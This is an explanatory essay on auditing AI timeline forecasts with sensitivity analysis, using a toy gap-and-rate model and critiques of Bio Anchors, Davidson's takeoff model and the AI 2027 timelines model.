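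An audit that stops at the model's output will miss the forecaster's final adjustments, which may be sensible but can be large. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Lifland moved the model's median for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of full coding automation by January 2030 was too confident, and cut it to 60%.

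British civil servants have a standard format for listing assumptions. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) recommends a log that describes each assumption, its effect and its reliability, and records when and why it was made, who made it and who approved it.

The next step is to mark each input as measured, inferred or guessed. An inferred input comes from measurements plus a further assumption, such as that a past trend will continue. *Uncertainty management in complex models* (Van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues, 2002) used a finer scale for an energy model. An input scored 4 for its empirical basis if it came from a large sample of direct measurements, 2 if it came from modelled or derived data, 1 if it was an educated guess and 0 if it was crude speculation. A separate score rated how closely the input matched what it was supposed to represent. This second score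 matters for AI because METR has measured time horizons directly, but they may be a poor stand-in for a programmer's whole job. In the small model, we will assume that the rate is inferred from past trends and the gap is a guess.

### Vary the inputs one at a time

Keep every input at its central value except one, and move that one across its range.

| What varies | Shortest wait (years) | Longest wait (years) |
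|---|---|---|
| Gap only | 15 | 25 |
| Rate only | 12 | 30 |
| Both together | 9 | 37.5 |

Varying the rate across its own range moves the answer by 18 years, and varying the gap across its range moves it by 10, so the rate looks more important. That difference nearly disappears if you change both by the same percentage, because raising the gap by 10% or lowering the rate by 10% makes the wait about 22 years. This second test measures how strongly the model responds to each input but ignores how uncertain each input is.

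The last row of the table shows the main weakness of one-at-a-time tests. They never combine a small gap with a fast rate, or a large gap with a slow one, so they miss both the shortest and the longest waits. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, treat the possible combinations of inputs as a cube with one dimension per input. Moving one input at a time from the centre never reaches the corners, and with ten inputs it leaves more than 99.75% of the space unexplored. They reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42% failed to explore the space properly.

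Testing one input at a time is adequate for a linear model, in which each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. It is also easy to understand, so it is a reasonable first step.

### Vary them together

A Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs at once, drawing random values for each run. If every value within the two ranges is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, and the inputs are independent, the small model gives a median of about 18 years. A tenth of the runs fall below 12 years and a tenth above 28. About one run in seven falls outside the range of 12 to 30 years found by varying one input at a time.

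The next job is to divide the spread among the inputs. The usual measure is the first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an output Y and an input Xᵢ, it is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

You calculate the numerator by fixing Xᵢ at one value, letting all the other inputs vary, and recording the average output. You then repeat this for many values of Xᵢ and take the variance of those averages. Dividing by the total variance gives the share that Xᵢ explains by itself. If the inputs are independent, learning the true value of Xᵢ would also reduce the variance by this fraction, on average.

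Simulation is unnecessary for the small model because log T = log G − log R, and the variances of independent terms add. If the two ranges express the same degree of confidence and the distributions of log G and log R have the same shape, each variance is proportional to the square of the range's width in logarithms. The widths are ln(15/9) = 0.51 for the gap and ln(1.0/0.4) = 0.92 for the rate, and their squares are 0.26 and 0.84. The rate therefore accounts for 0.84/1.10, or about three quarters, of the variance in log T.

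These shares add up to 100% on the logarithmic scale but slightly less in years, because the effect of the gap depends on the rate. Widening the gap from 9 to 15 adds 15 years if the rate is 0.4, but only 6 if it is 1.0. This interaction accounts for less than 2% of the variance here. To detect interactions, modellers calculate each input's total-order index, which adds every interaction involving that input to its first-order share. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) explains that the difference between the index and the first-order share measures how much the input's influence depends on the other inputs.

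The result can change with the question. Suppose a government wants to know whether the milestone will arrive within 12 years. The one-at-a-time test never produces a wait below 12 years, which suggests that the milestone can't arrive that early, but it does in about 9% of the simulated runs. For this yes-or-no question, the rate alone explains 31% of the variance and the gap alone explains 13%. The remaining share, roughly 55%, is interaction, because an early date usually takes both a small gap and a fast rate. Saltelli and colleagues therefore advise tying each analysis to a particular question instead of to the model in general.

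Kwa's smaller model for METR has a similar pattern. Kwa plotted the median date of 99% automation against each input while drawing the others at random. The two inputs with large effects were how quickly software research gets harder and how much more efficient AI must become to automate a further share of the work. A high value for the first still gave a median date of about 2034, and the second moved it into 2036 only near the top of its range. Kwa concluded that dates after 2036 would need high values of both.

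Varying all the inputs together also tends to expose bugs, because it runs the code with combinations nobody has tried. Saltelli and colleagues say that doing this usually turns up an error in the model.

### Set influence beside evidence

The inputs to worry about are those that strongly affect the answer and have little evidence behind them. A wild guess does little harm if the answer barely depends on it, and influential inputs aren't a problem when they are well supported.

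Van der Sluijs and colleagues tested their energy model, which had 300 inputs and projected carbon dioxide emissions. They varied every input between half and one and a half times its usual value, and about a third had a noticeable effect. At a workshop, 19 experts then scored the evidence for 39 of the inputs, mostly ones that had shown an effect. The researchers plotted each input's influence against the strength of its evidence, and called the corner with high influence and weak evidence the "danger zone". Three inputs came close to it: structural change in the economy, population, and the rate at which energy efficiency improves without any change in prices.

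The scores were less precise than the diagram makes them look. Most of the averages fell in a narrow band. Experts who had discussed an input in the same group also agreed with one another more than with the other groups, so some of the agreement came from the discussion. The error bars, which show how far the experts disagreed, are therefore at least as useful as the averages. For AI, an auditor could collect estimates from people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress, and note which inputs they disagree on.

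*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that the rate and ceiling of research automation are very uncertain and dominate the output of Davidson's takeoff model. Readers can look into which parameters matter most using a report in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, though Epoch calls that analysis superficial.

The AI Futures Project has published a three-input model that works much like the gap-and-rate example. It calculates when coding uplift will be high enough for full coding automation, assuming that uplift minus one keeps doubling at a fixed pace. Kokotajlo's central values were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

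Raising the required uplift to 32, the median figure from the project's full model, adds less than four months to the wait. Shortening the doubling time to 3.5 months, closer to what surveys of Anthropic's staff imply, shortens it by about six. But changing today's uplift from 4 to 1.04, the extremes of the evidence Kokotajlo weighed, lengthens the wait from 13 months to 44. The three changes aren't equally extreme, so the ranking is rough, but today's uplift seems to be the largest source of uncertainty in this forecast.

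### How the ranking can mislead

Suppose the modeller in the gap-and-rate example had fixed the rate at 0.6 in the code. The same analysis would attribute 100% of the variance to the gap, and the range of answers would shrink from 9–37.5 years to 15–25 years, even though nobody had learned anything about the rate. Readers who trusted the ranking would argue about the gap and ignore the rate, which mattered three times as much.

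Sensitivity analysis cannot flag an input that has no range, however wrong its value is, because the input never varies. Bio Anchors gave no range to its rate of algorithmic progress, and the *AI 2027* timelines model fixed several constants in its code. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano et al., 2023) therefore includes the choice of which inputs to treat as uncertain among the modeller's assumptions.

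In his test, Kwa fixed the current growth of software efficiency at fivefold a year and used fixed schedules for the future growth of computing power and human labour, so the test couldn't show whether any of these mattered. He was open about this, and presented the forecast as what happens at current rates of progress. He also named the measurement of algorithmic progress, whose current rate he had fixed, as one of the two key uncertainties. Readers who see only the chart may not notice that the ranking leaves these inputs out.

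The remedy is to give every constant a provisional range for at least one run, as Van der Sluijs and colleagues did with their 300 inputs. An auditor who varied the typed-in rate from half to one and a half times its value would get waits of 13 to 40 years, and would see that the rate needed a proper range.

Ranges that are too narrow cause the same problem but are harder to notice. If the modeller had given the rate a range of 0.55 to 0.65, it would account for only about 10% of the variance. The gap explains more of the variance than the rate does whenever the rate's range is narrower than roughly 0.46 to 0.77. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may "massage" their ranges because honest ones give an embarrassingly wide forecast. Modellers can also make ranges too narrow by accident, since people tend to be overconfident about quantities they don't know. One check is to repeat the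 simulation with ranges supplied by somebody who disagrees. Epoch AI offers something similar for Davidson's model, a second simulation with a more aggressive distribution for the computation that full automation requires.

Most analyses also draw each input separately, which assumes that learning one would tell us nothing about the others. In the small model, suppose algorithms have improved more than the forecaster thinks. Then today's systems are closer to the milestone and the rate is higher, so a small gap tends to go with a fast rate. If the logarithms of the gap and the rate have a correlation of −0.5, the variance of the answer is about 43% larger than in a simulation that draws them independently. The correlation can also be positive. A forecaster might estimate the gap by extending a benchmark trend, counting how many orders of magnitude each past improvement took. A higher estimate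 of the rate then also makes the gap larger, and the two errors partly cancel. In the uplift model, the estimates of today's uplift and its doubling time both rely on the same staff surveys, so an auditor should vary those two together.

Finally, a modeller may vary the inputs but never the equation. T = G/R implicitly fixes the yearly growth of the rate at zero. If the rate instead rises by 5% a year from 0.6, the central wait falls from 20 years to about 14. If it falls by 5% a year, AI never quite covers the 12 orders of magnitude. The ranking won't reflect either possibility until the modeller adds the rate's growth as an input. The AI Futures Project now does something like this for one part of its model. Each forecaster assigns weights to the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods, and the model combines the results. An auditor can then treat the choice of method as another input.

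### Decide what to measure next

A forecast of 9 to 37.5 years is a poor guide to timing, but the analysis behind it can still be useful because it shows which measurement would narrow the range most. *The future of sensitivity analysis* calls this assessing "data worth". Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if someone learned a fact before making it.

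Suppose the decision is to state a number, and the penalty is the squared error. The best number is the average of the model's output, and the expected penalty is the output's variance. Learning Xᵢ exactly would lower that penalty, on average, by Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]). *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) points out that this reduction, divided by the output's variance, is the first-order Sobol index.

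The small model's answer is typically off by a factor of about 1.35, measured on the logarithmic scale. Learning the gap exactly would reduce this factor only to 1.30, whereas learning the rate exactly would reduce it to 1.16. Studies seldom settle anything exactly, but one that only halved the width of the rate's range, in logarithms, would remove 57% of the variance, more than twice what learning the gap exactly would remove. Unless the rate is much more expensive to study, the money should go to studying the rate, even though the gap is the input that rests on a guess.

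One study can also narrow several inputs. To estimate the study's value, a modeller calculates the index for those inputs as a group, which includes the interactions between them. In a note for METR, Kwa suggests repeating trials of AI's uplift over time. A single trial would show roughly how much research work AI can do today, and a series would also show how fast that share rises as AI improves, one of the two inputs that moved Kwa's dates most. He also suggests giving older models the tasks that people now use newer ones for, and counting how many kinds of work AI takes over each year.

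These values depend on the model and on the decision. If the equation is wrong, the measurement that is most valuable in the model may be of little use in reality. A government whose preparations would take 40 years should start now under every combination of gap and rate in the example, so neither measurement would affect its choice. If the preparations would take 12 years, the chance of an early date matters, and much of the value comes from learning the gap and the rate together.

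## Bio Anchors: brain comparisons, task length and the growth rate that mattered most

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report has the same basic form as the gap-and-rate example. She estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI (AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) and how fast the affordable amount of computation was growing. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. Many forecasters now think that was about twenty years too late, but they disagree about which input caused the error.

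### From a brain to a training run

Cotra started from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, give or take a factor of a hundred. She assumed that transformative AI would need ten times as many, because people's designs are often less efficient than nature's.

Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. The formula that Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used is

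training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the system performs per second of experience, and P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of examples the system must learn from. With α at about 0.8, a system with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples. H is the horizon length, or how long a task must run before it produces feedback on the system's performance. Predicting the next word gives feedback at once, but running a company might take years to do so.

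Cotra gave the example of an AI that learns new video games as quickly as a person does. She assumed 10¹¹ operations a second, 3 billion parameters and a horizon of one hour. With K at 1,700, training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and cost about $200 million at 2020 prices. If the system could learn the same thing from one-second tasks, training would cost about $60,000.

Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, and she thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A transformative system would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution developed that ability over many generations, so it might take months or years of experience to tell which of two systems learns better. But human feedback can stand in for distant results, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. Cotra therefore used three versions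 of this calculation, with typical horizons of 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year.

Cotra added three anchors of other kinds. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, about 10²⁴ operations. She multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because AI systems already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She then raised the result to 10²⁸, because companies could already afford smaller amounts of computation and nobody had built transformative AI with them.

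The genome anchor keeps the brain's processing speed but sets the number of parameters at 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome, and uses a horizon of several years. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Treating the average ancestor as a tiny worm, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²¹ animals and by 10⁴ operations per second per animal, and got 10⁴¹ operations.

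### When somebody could pay for it

In 2020, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations. Training with the 9-hour horizon would have cost about 3 × 10¹⁷ dollars, thousands of times the world's annual output. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander goes through the three trends that bring this within reach:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years. It had recently been taking three or four, but Cotra expected new chips to restore the older trend.
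- Spending on the largest training run rises from about $1 million to $1 billion by 2025. It then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of national output.
- Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years.

From 2025, these trends multiply effective compute by about 1.32 × 1.41 × 1.32, or roughly 2.5, each year. The dates in the table are rough estimates calculated from the central values. Cotra's own model uses a wide distribution for each anchor and limits how far the trends can run, so its medians differ from these dates.

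| Anchor | Operations needed (median) | Weight | Rough date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2027 |
| Short horizon (32 seconds) | 10³¹ | 20% | 2035 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 2041 |
| Medium horizon (9 hours) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2044 |
| Long horizon (1 year) | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2058 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2070 |
| More than any anchor | – | 10% | Not this century |

The weighted mix gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050, which was close to her all-things-considered view.

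Cotra chose the weights by judgment, and wrote that they depended on intuitions that differ from person to person. The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft, and according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, his main criticism was of its "ecumenical" approach. He pointed out that two normal distributions for the same quantity combine into one whose mean is an average weighted toward the more precise estimate. That method treats the anchors as noisy measurements of one number, and the result is narrower than any of them. Cotra's mixture instead treats them as rival theories, one of which is right. The mixture seems more appropriate, since a child's upbringing and the whole of evolution are hardly two measurements of the same thing, but its weights still rest on her judgment.

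*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040. Her main reasons included a lower bar for transformative AI, which she now took to mean AI that automates AI research. She also thought short horizons more plausible, expected early AI products to attract money and speed up research, and had seen larger models keep improving. Most of the revision therefore concerned how much computation AI would need and what would count as success, and a new measurement of algorithmic progress was not among the main reasons.

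### Why removing most of the anchors hardly matters

Cotra's critics mostly attacked the anchors, but Alexander found in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that removing every anchor except the medium horizon barely changes the model's estimates. This is surprising if horizon length was the biggest uncertainty.

In the table, the three anchors that require the least compute have 35% of the weight between them, and the medium horizon brings the total to 65%. The halfway point therefore falls within the medium horizon, with or without the other anchors. Lopsided weights would affect the median more. Moving the medium horizon's 30 points to the short horizon would move the halfway point to about 2035, and moving them to the long horizon would move it to about 2058. These shifts would be smaller in the full model, because its distributions overlap. Horizon length had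 a large effect on the forecast's spread but little on its median, because Cotra had put similar weight on either side of the medium horizon.

She had no such protection against a wrong growth rate. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes n/log₁₀(g) years to increase by n orders of magnitude.

| Yearly growth | 3 orders of magnitude | 7 orders (short to long horizon) | 12 orders |
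|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 7.5 years | 18 years | 30 years |
| 3.6-fold | 5.4 years | 13 years | 22 years |
| 10.7-fold | 2.9 years | 7 years | 12 years |

The medium horizon requires roughly twelve orders of magnitude more compute than the largest training run of 2020. An error of three orders in that requirement shifts the forecast by seven and a half years if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but by less than three years if it grows 10.7-fold. Moving from the slower rate to the faster one brings the forecast forward by about 18 years, because it shortens the time needed for all twelve orders. To get the same change at the slower rate, Cotra would have had to cut the requirement by a factor of more than ten million, to below even the lifetime anchor.

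A reader of Alexander's 2022 review could easily miss how sensitive the model is to individual inputs. He changed several at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065 because some changes offset others. Giving more weight to the lifetime anchor and assuming faster algorithmic progress brought the date forward. Slower hardware progress, a spending ceiling one-tenth as high and lower economic growth pushed it back. Before spending reached its ceiling, the changes to algorithms and hardware nearly cancelled out, leaving growth at about 2.7-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

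The retrospective also uses METR's time horizons to judge the anchors. Alexander considers the short horizon ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, whereas Cotra's horizon is how long a system runs before it gets feedback during training. Language models learn largely by predicting the next word, which has about the shortest horizon possible. Yet by early 2026 they could do tasks that take people hours, and Faisal's figure for the newest models in November is about a working week. This seems to support the short horizon rather than rule it out, but it isn't conclusive, because developers also train these systems on longer tasks.

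### Where the growth figures come from

Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI later estimated about 200%, or a threefold improvement.

Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012. The best 2019 system needed 1/44 as much as AlexNet had. The computation needed had halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency rose 68% a year. Cotra also had a summary of a 2013 study of six fields, in which the halving time ranged from 13 to 36 months.

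She then chose a halving time of two to three years, longer than the paper's. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a simple benchmark but not on a transformative system that nobody has built. She wrote that this adjustment left "massive room for judgment" and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Without the adjustment, the figure would still have been 68%, so the adjustment accounts for only about a third of the error on a logarithmic scale.

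Most of the error came from relying on an old, easy task. Alexander explains that measured algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten depending on the task, and is faster at the frontier, where there is more left to improve. His 2022 review quotes a similar observation about chess from Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on the report. A modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computation the winner used. But better software matters much more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could not reach it by using more computation. The right rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the level of performance, so using a single rate is partly a choice of functional form.

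The retrospective's figures for total growth call for some caution because Alexander uses 3.6 for two different quantities. He writes that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. But he also gives 3.6 as the growth in physical computation alone in Epoch's data, which he multiplies by 3.0 for algorithms to get 10.7. He took Epoch's numbers from *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), John Crox's reassessment of Davidson's takeoff model. Crox puts growth at about 2.5-fold under Davidson's original assumptions and about 12-fold using Epoch's data.

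A growth rate of 2.5-fold a year also fits Cotra's forecast better. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold every year from 2020, it would increase by twelve orders of magnitude by 2042, ten years before her median. In her model, effective compute grows very fast until 2025, because spending rises a thousandfold, and then grows about 2.5-fold a year. Growth slows further in the 2040s, once spending reaches its ceiling.

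The difference between 10.7 and 12 comes from Epoch's estimates of physical computation. Crox notes that the components don't match the total. Spending grew 2.6-fold a year and hardware became 35% more cost-effective each year, which together give 3.5-fold growth, but Epoch's headline figure for training computation was 4.6-fold. The discrepancy hardly matters, because twelve orders of magnitude take 11 or 12 years either way.

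The share of the error that came from algorithms matters more. According to Alexander, Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices and got "killed on algorithmic progress". We can test this by correcting her growth rates from 2025 onwards, which cross twelve orders of magnitude in about 30 years. Correcting only the algorithms shortens that to 16 years, correcting only the growth of physical computation, to 3.6-fold a year, shortens it to 18, and correcting both shortens it to 12.

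So the two corrections are about equally large. Alexander's praise is fair for the years up to 2025, since Cotra foresaw training runs that would have sounded absurdly expensive in 2020. But after that she had spending double only every two years, while in Epoch's data it more than doubles every year. Crox expects this growth to slow around 2030, when a new generation of data centres would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If it does, Cotra's lower rate would be less wrong over the whole period.

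### What the rerun of Davidson's model changed

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch's numbers. But Crox made two changes, so better growth data may not have repaired the forecast on its own.

| Inputs to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth figures | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
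| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The headline date of about 2030 is the mean after Crox also considered slower and faster scenarios, which run from 2026 to 2035.

Changing only the growth figures moved the date by five or six years, and lowering only the compute requirement moved it by about eight. Davidson had assumed that full automation would take 10³⁶ operations with 2022 algorithms. Crox lowered this by almost four orders of magnitude, to 2 × 10³². He judged that AI systems from late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. He then took Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude, and calculated how much further AI had to go.

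Epoch measured the growth rates, although algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than physical computation. The 2.5% is a judgment that Crox himself calls hard to ground in data, and the six orders of magnitude are Davidson's guess. Half or more of the move to 2030 therefore came from replacing one guess about the requirement with another. The new guess has an advantage over a comparison with brains because it starts from what existing AI can do, and forecasters can revise it as AI takes over more tasks.

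*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) makes a related criticism, arguing that estimating the computation AI needs is the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The rerun supports this criticism somewhat in the case of Davidson's model, which started from her distribution. It doesn't prove the point, because nobody has yet trained an AI that can automate the whole economy and the true requirement is still unknown.

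### The critics and their targets

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the method in a December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He pointed out that the brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict when AI will arrive by asking when a computer could draw 20 watts. He thought computation was no better a guide, because AI and brains use it so differently. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988 and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 2008, computers reached the computing power he had specified, but human-level AI did not follow.

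Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that power use would be worth extrapolating if AI improved steadily with it and insect-like abilities had appeared at insect-like power levels. He thought AI's abilities were related to computation in this way. He was also more generous to Moravec, whose forecast he thought looked good compared with the usual opinion in 1988 that AI was a long way off.

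The evidence so far has favoured Cotra on this point. Alexander finds that AI kept improving fairly predictably with effective compute between 2020 and early 2026, without the paradigm change that Yudkowsky expected. This supports the link between computation and progress, but it doesn't show that comparison with a brain is the right way to set the endpoint.

Yudkowsky's second objection came closer to the model's real weakness. If better algorithms had halved the computation required every two to three years, as Cotra assumed, they would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. The techniques of 2006 could then have matched the AI of 2021 by using 50 times as much computation, which is plainly false. Yudkowsky concluded that a steady rate can't represent breakthroughs. Even if he was wrong about that, his example is evidence that progress at the frontier was much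 faster than Cotra assumed.

He also suspected that the inputs were loose enough to produce whatever date felt reasonable. A half-joking rule named after the writer Charles Platt is that AI forecasts always put AI thirty years away, and Cotra's 2020 median was 2050. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts don't fit the rule closely and that his own median was forty years away. There is no sign that Cotra aimed for thirty years, but she did make judgment calls that a reader couldn't see from the final date. For instance, she saw straightforward ways to improve on evolution but didn't adjust the evolution anchor for them, calling this "an easy fudge" to make up for computation she might have missed.

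The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model was little more than the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even a rerun of evolution becomes affordable. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model was still useful for calculating when there would be enough computation. But he credited Nostalgebraist with seeing that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist had also remarked in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers.

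Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, came closest to identifying the problem. He argued in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and that her model was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic progress and hardware prices. Without ranges for these values, a sensitivity analysis could not show how much either one mattered. Cotra let readers change them in a spreadsheet, but readers first had to suspect which one to change.

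Her report already included halving times of 13 to 36 months for algorithmic progress. If she had used them as a range and kept her other trends, twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 22 to 32 years. That ten-year difference would have shown that algorithmic progress deserved more research. The range would still not have produced the right answer, since even a 13-month halving time is an efficiency gain of only 90% a year.

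In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn estimated that transformative AI would most likely arrive between 2025 and 2040. He also used the anchor weights to account for wars, pandemics and other things the model leaves out, and told readers to look only at the final distribution. The adjustment may have improved the forecast, but the weights no longer represented his beliefs about the anchors, so readers could not argue with them one by one.

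Another explanation for the late dates is that Cotra left out AI's help with AI research. In December 2025, Yudkowsky charged in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy had let bad timelines guide its funding. One reply blamed most of the error on Cotra's omission, which it said Davidson's report had corrected. Davidson's median was still 2043, though, and Alexander thought in early 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research had barely begun. This feedback may well explain why the last stretch of progress goes faster, but it explains little of the growth between 2020 and 2025, which had already exceeded the model's forecast.

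### Bounds instead of a date

Karnofsky mainly defended the model as a way to bound AI timelines, not to pick out a year. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that nobody would build transformative AI the way the model assumes, and that computation was probably not the only obstacle. He valued the model because it showed that by 2060 companies could afford almost any training run they might conceivably need. That left decades to solve the other problems, so he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then.

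He estimated at least a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He had little sympathy for estimates for 2036 that were below 10% or above 50%.

The argument about 2060 holds up well, because growth has been faster than Cotra assumed and companies will reach any given amount of computation sooner. But faster growth weakens the case for putting the probability at no more than 50% by 2036, because Karnofsky partly relied on how hard it would be to afford long-horizon training by then. If computation grew 10.7-fold a year from 2020, even the long horizon's 10³⁸ operations would be within reach by about 2035. Karnofsky had called the growth estimates very simple but did not expect better ones to change the picture radically, as they have for the near term.

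### What the structure was worth

Alexander finds the episode encouraging for forecasters because, with two inputs corrected, the 2020 forecast would still have looked good six years later. But his overall conclusion is mixed, because one bad estimate was enough to make the date wrong. The arithmetic partly supports him. With the later growth figures, the medium horizon gives a date in the early 2030s.

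This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Alexander knew which inputs to correct because he had seen how things turned out, and a forecaster in 2020 could have "corrected" other inputs in the wrong direction. The corrected date also matches other forecasts rather than an actual event, and some of those forecasts are related to Cotra's. Kokotajlo, for example, has praised her framework and used it with his own estimates of the computation required instead of the biological anchors. Forecasters who share a framework and use similar growth rates can be expected to get similar dates.

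The structure of Bio Anchors implied that transformative AI would arrive around 2050 if effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, but in the early 2030s if it grew tenfold. This relationship wasn't obvious from the list of inputs, and few people had worked it out in 2020. It didn't depend on knowing which growth rate was right. It did depend on a guess that transformative AI would require about 10³⁵ operations, but with tenfold growth, an error of three orders of magnitude in that guess changes the date by only about three years.

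The published median was much less informative than the model's relationship between growth and dates, because it relied on one poorly researched growth rate, with no range. The biological comparisons took up much of the report and attracted most of the criticism, but they mainly widened the forecast. A funder who focused on the relationship between growth and dates would have had good reason to pay for better measurements of algorithmic progress, on which Cotra knew of only two systematic studies.

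## The AI 2027 timelines model: a growth curve that reaches infinity

Bio Anchors used the brain to estimate how far AI had to go. By early 2025, METR had measured something closer to the goal, the length of software tasks that AI could complete. To support the *AI 2027* scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extended the trend in this length to predict when a leading AI company would have a Superhuman Coder. This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power.

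### The trend and the thresholds

Between 2019 and early 2025, METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. The systems from 2024 onwards suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, but there were only a few of them.

Lifland and Jurkovic used a stricter success rate of 80%, which makes each horizon about five times shorter. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. For future growth, they chose a central doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. The central figure was a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent trends.

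Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed widely about the time horizon a Superhuman Coder would need. Lifland thought it would have to handle real jobs that take a top engineer about six months. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale, because METR's tasks are easier than real work and the people it timed were not top experts. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic chose a month and a half. The model counts 2,000 working hours to a year, so Lifland's threshold is 20,000 hours and Jurkovic's is 250.

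The model then adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal systems are better than the ones they release.

### Every horizon within 45 months

In each run, the simulation picks one of three shapes for future growth: exponential, superexponential (each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before), or slowing. Lifland gave these shapes chances of 45%, 45% and 10%, and Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%.

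The write-up contains almost no equations. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out what the 10% rule implies. With the central values, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time for n doublings, in months, is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never reaches 45. The curve therefore passes every possible horizon within 45 months, or by about the start of 2029. After that, the curve has no meaningful value. When titotal entered the year 2030, the formula returned a complex number.

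Going from 15 minutes to 250 hours takes about 10 doublings, and going from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours takes about 16.3. The table shows how many months each takes if the 10% is changed. It leaves out AI's help with research, which would shorten all of these times.

| How much less time each doubling takes | To 1.5 months | To 10 years | To infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 | 73 | Never |
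| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |
| 20% | 20 | 22 | 22.5 |

Under the 10% rule, the choice of threshold affects the forecast date much less than it does on the exponential curve. The two forecasters' thresholds differ 80-fold, which moves the date by 28 months on the exponential curve but only 8 on the superexponential one. Lifland's full range of thresholds spans a factor of 14,400, which moves the date by 62 months on the exponential curve and 13 on the superexponential one.

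Nobody can measure the threshold, and nobody has measured the 10% on which the date now depends. In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic gave no range for it and, as titotal complained, no explanation. Lifland added a range in May, which moved his median by only about a month. A range centred near the old value can leave the median almost unchanged and still make very early and very late dates more likely.

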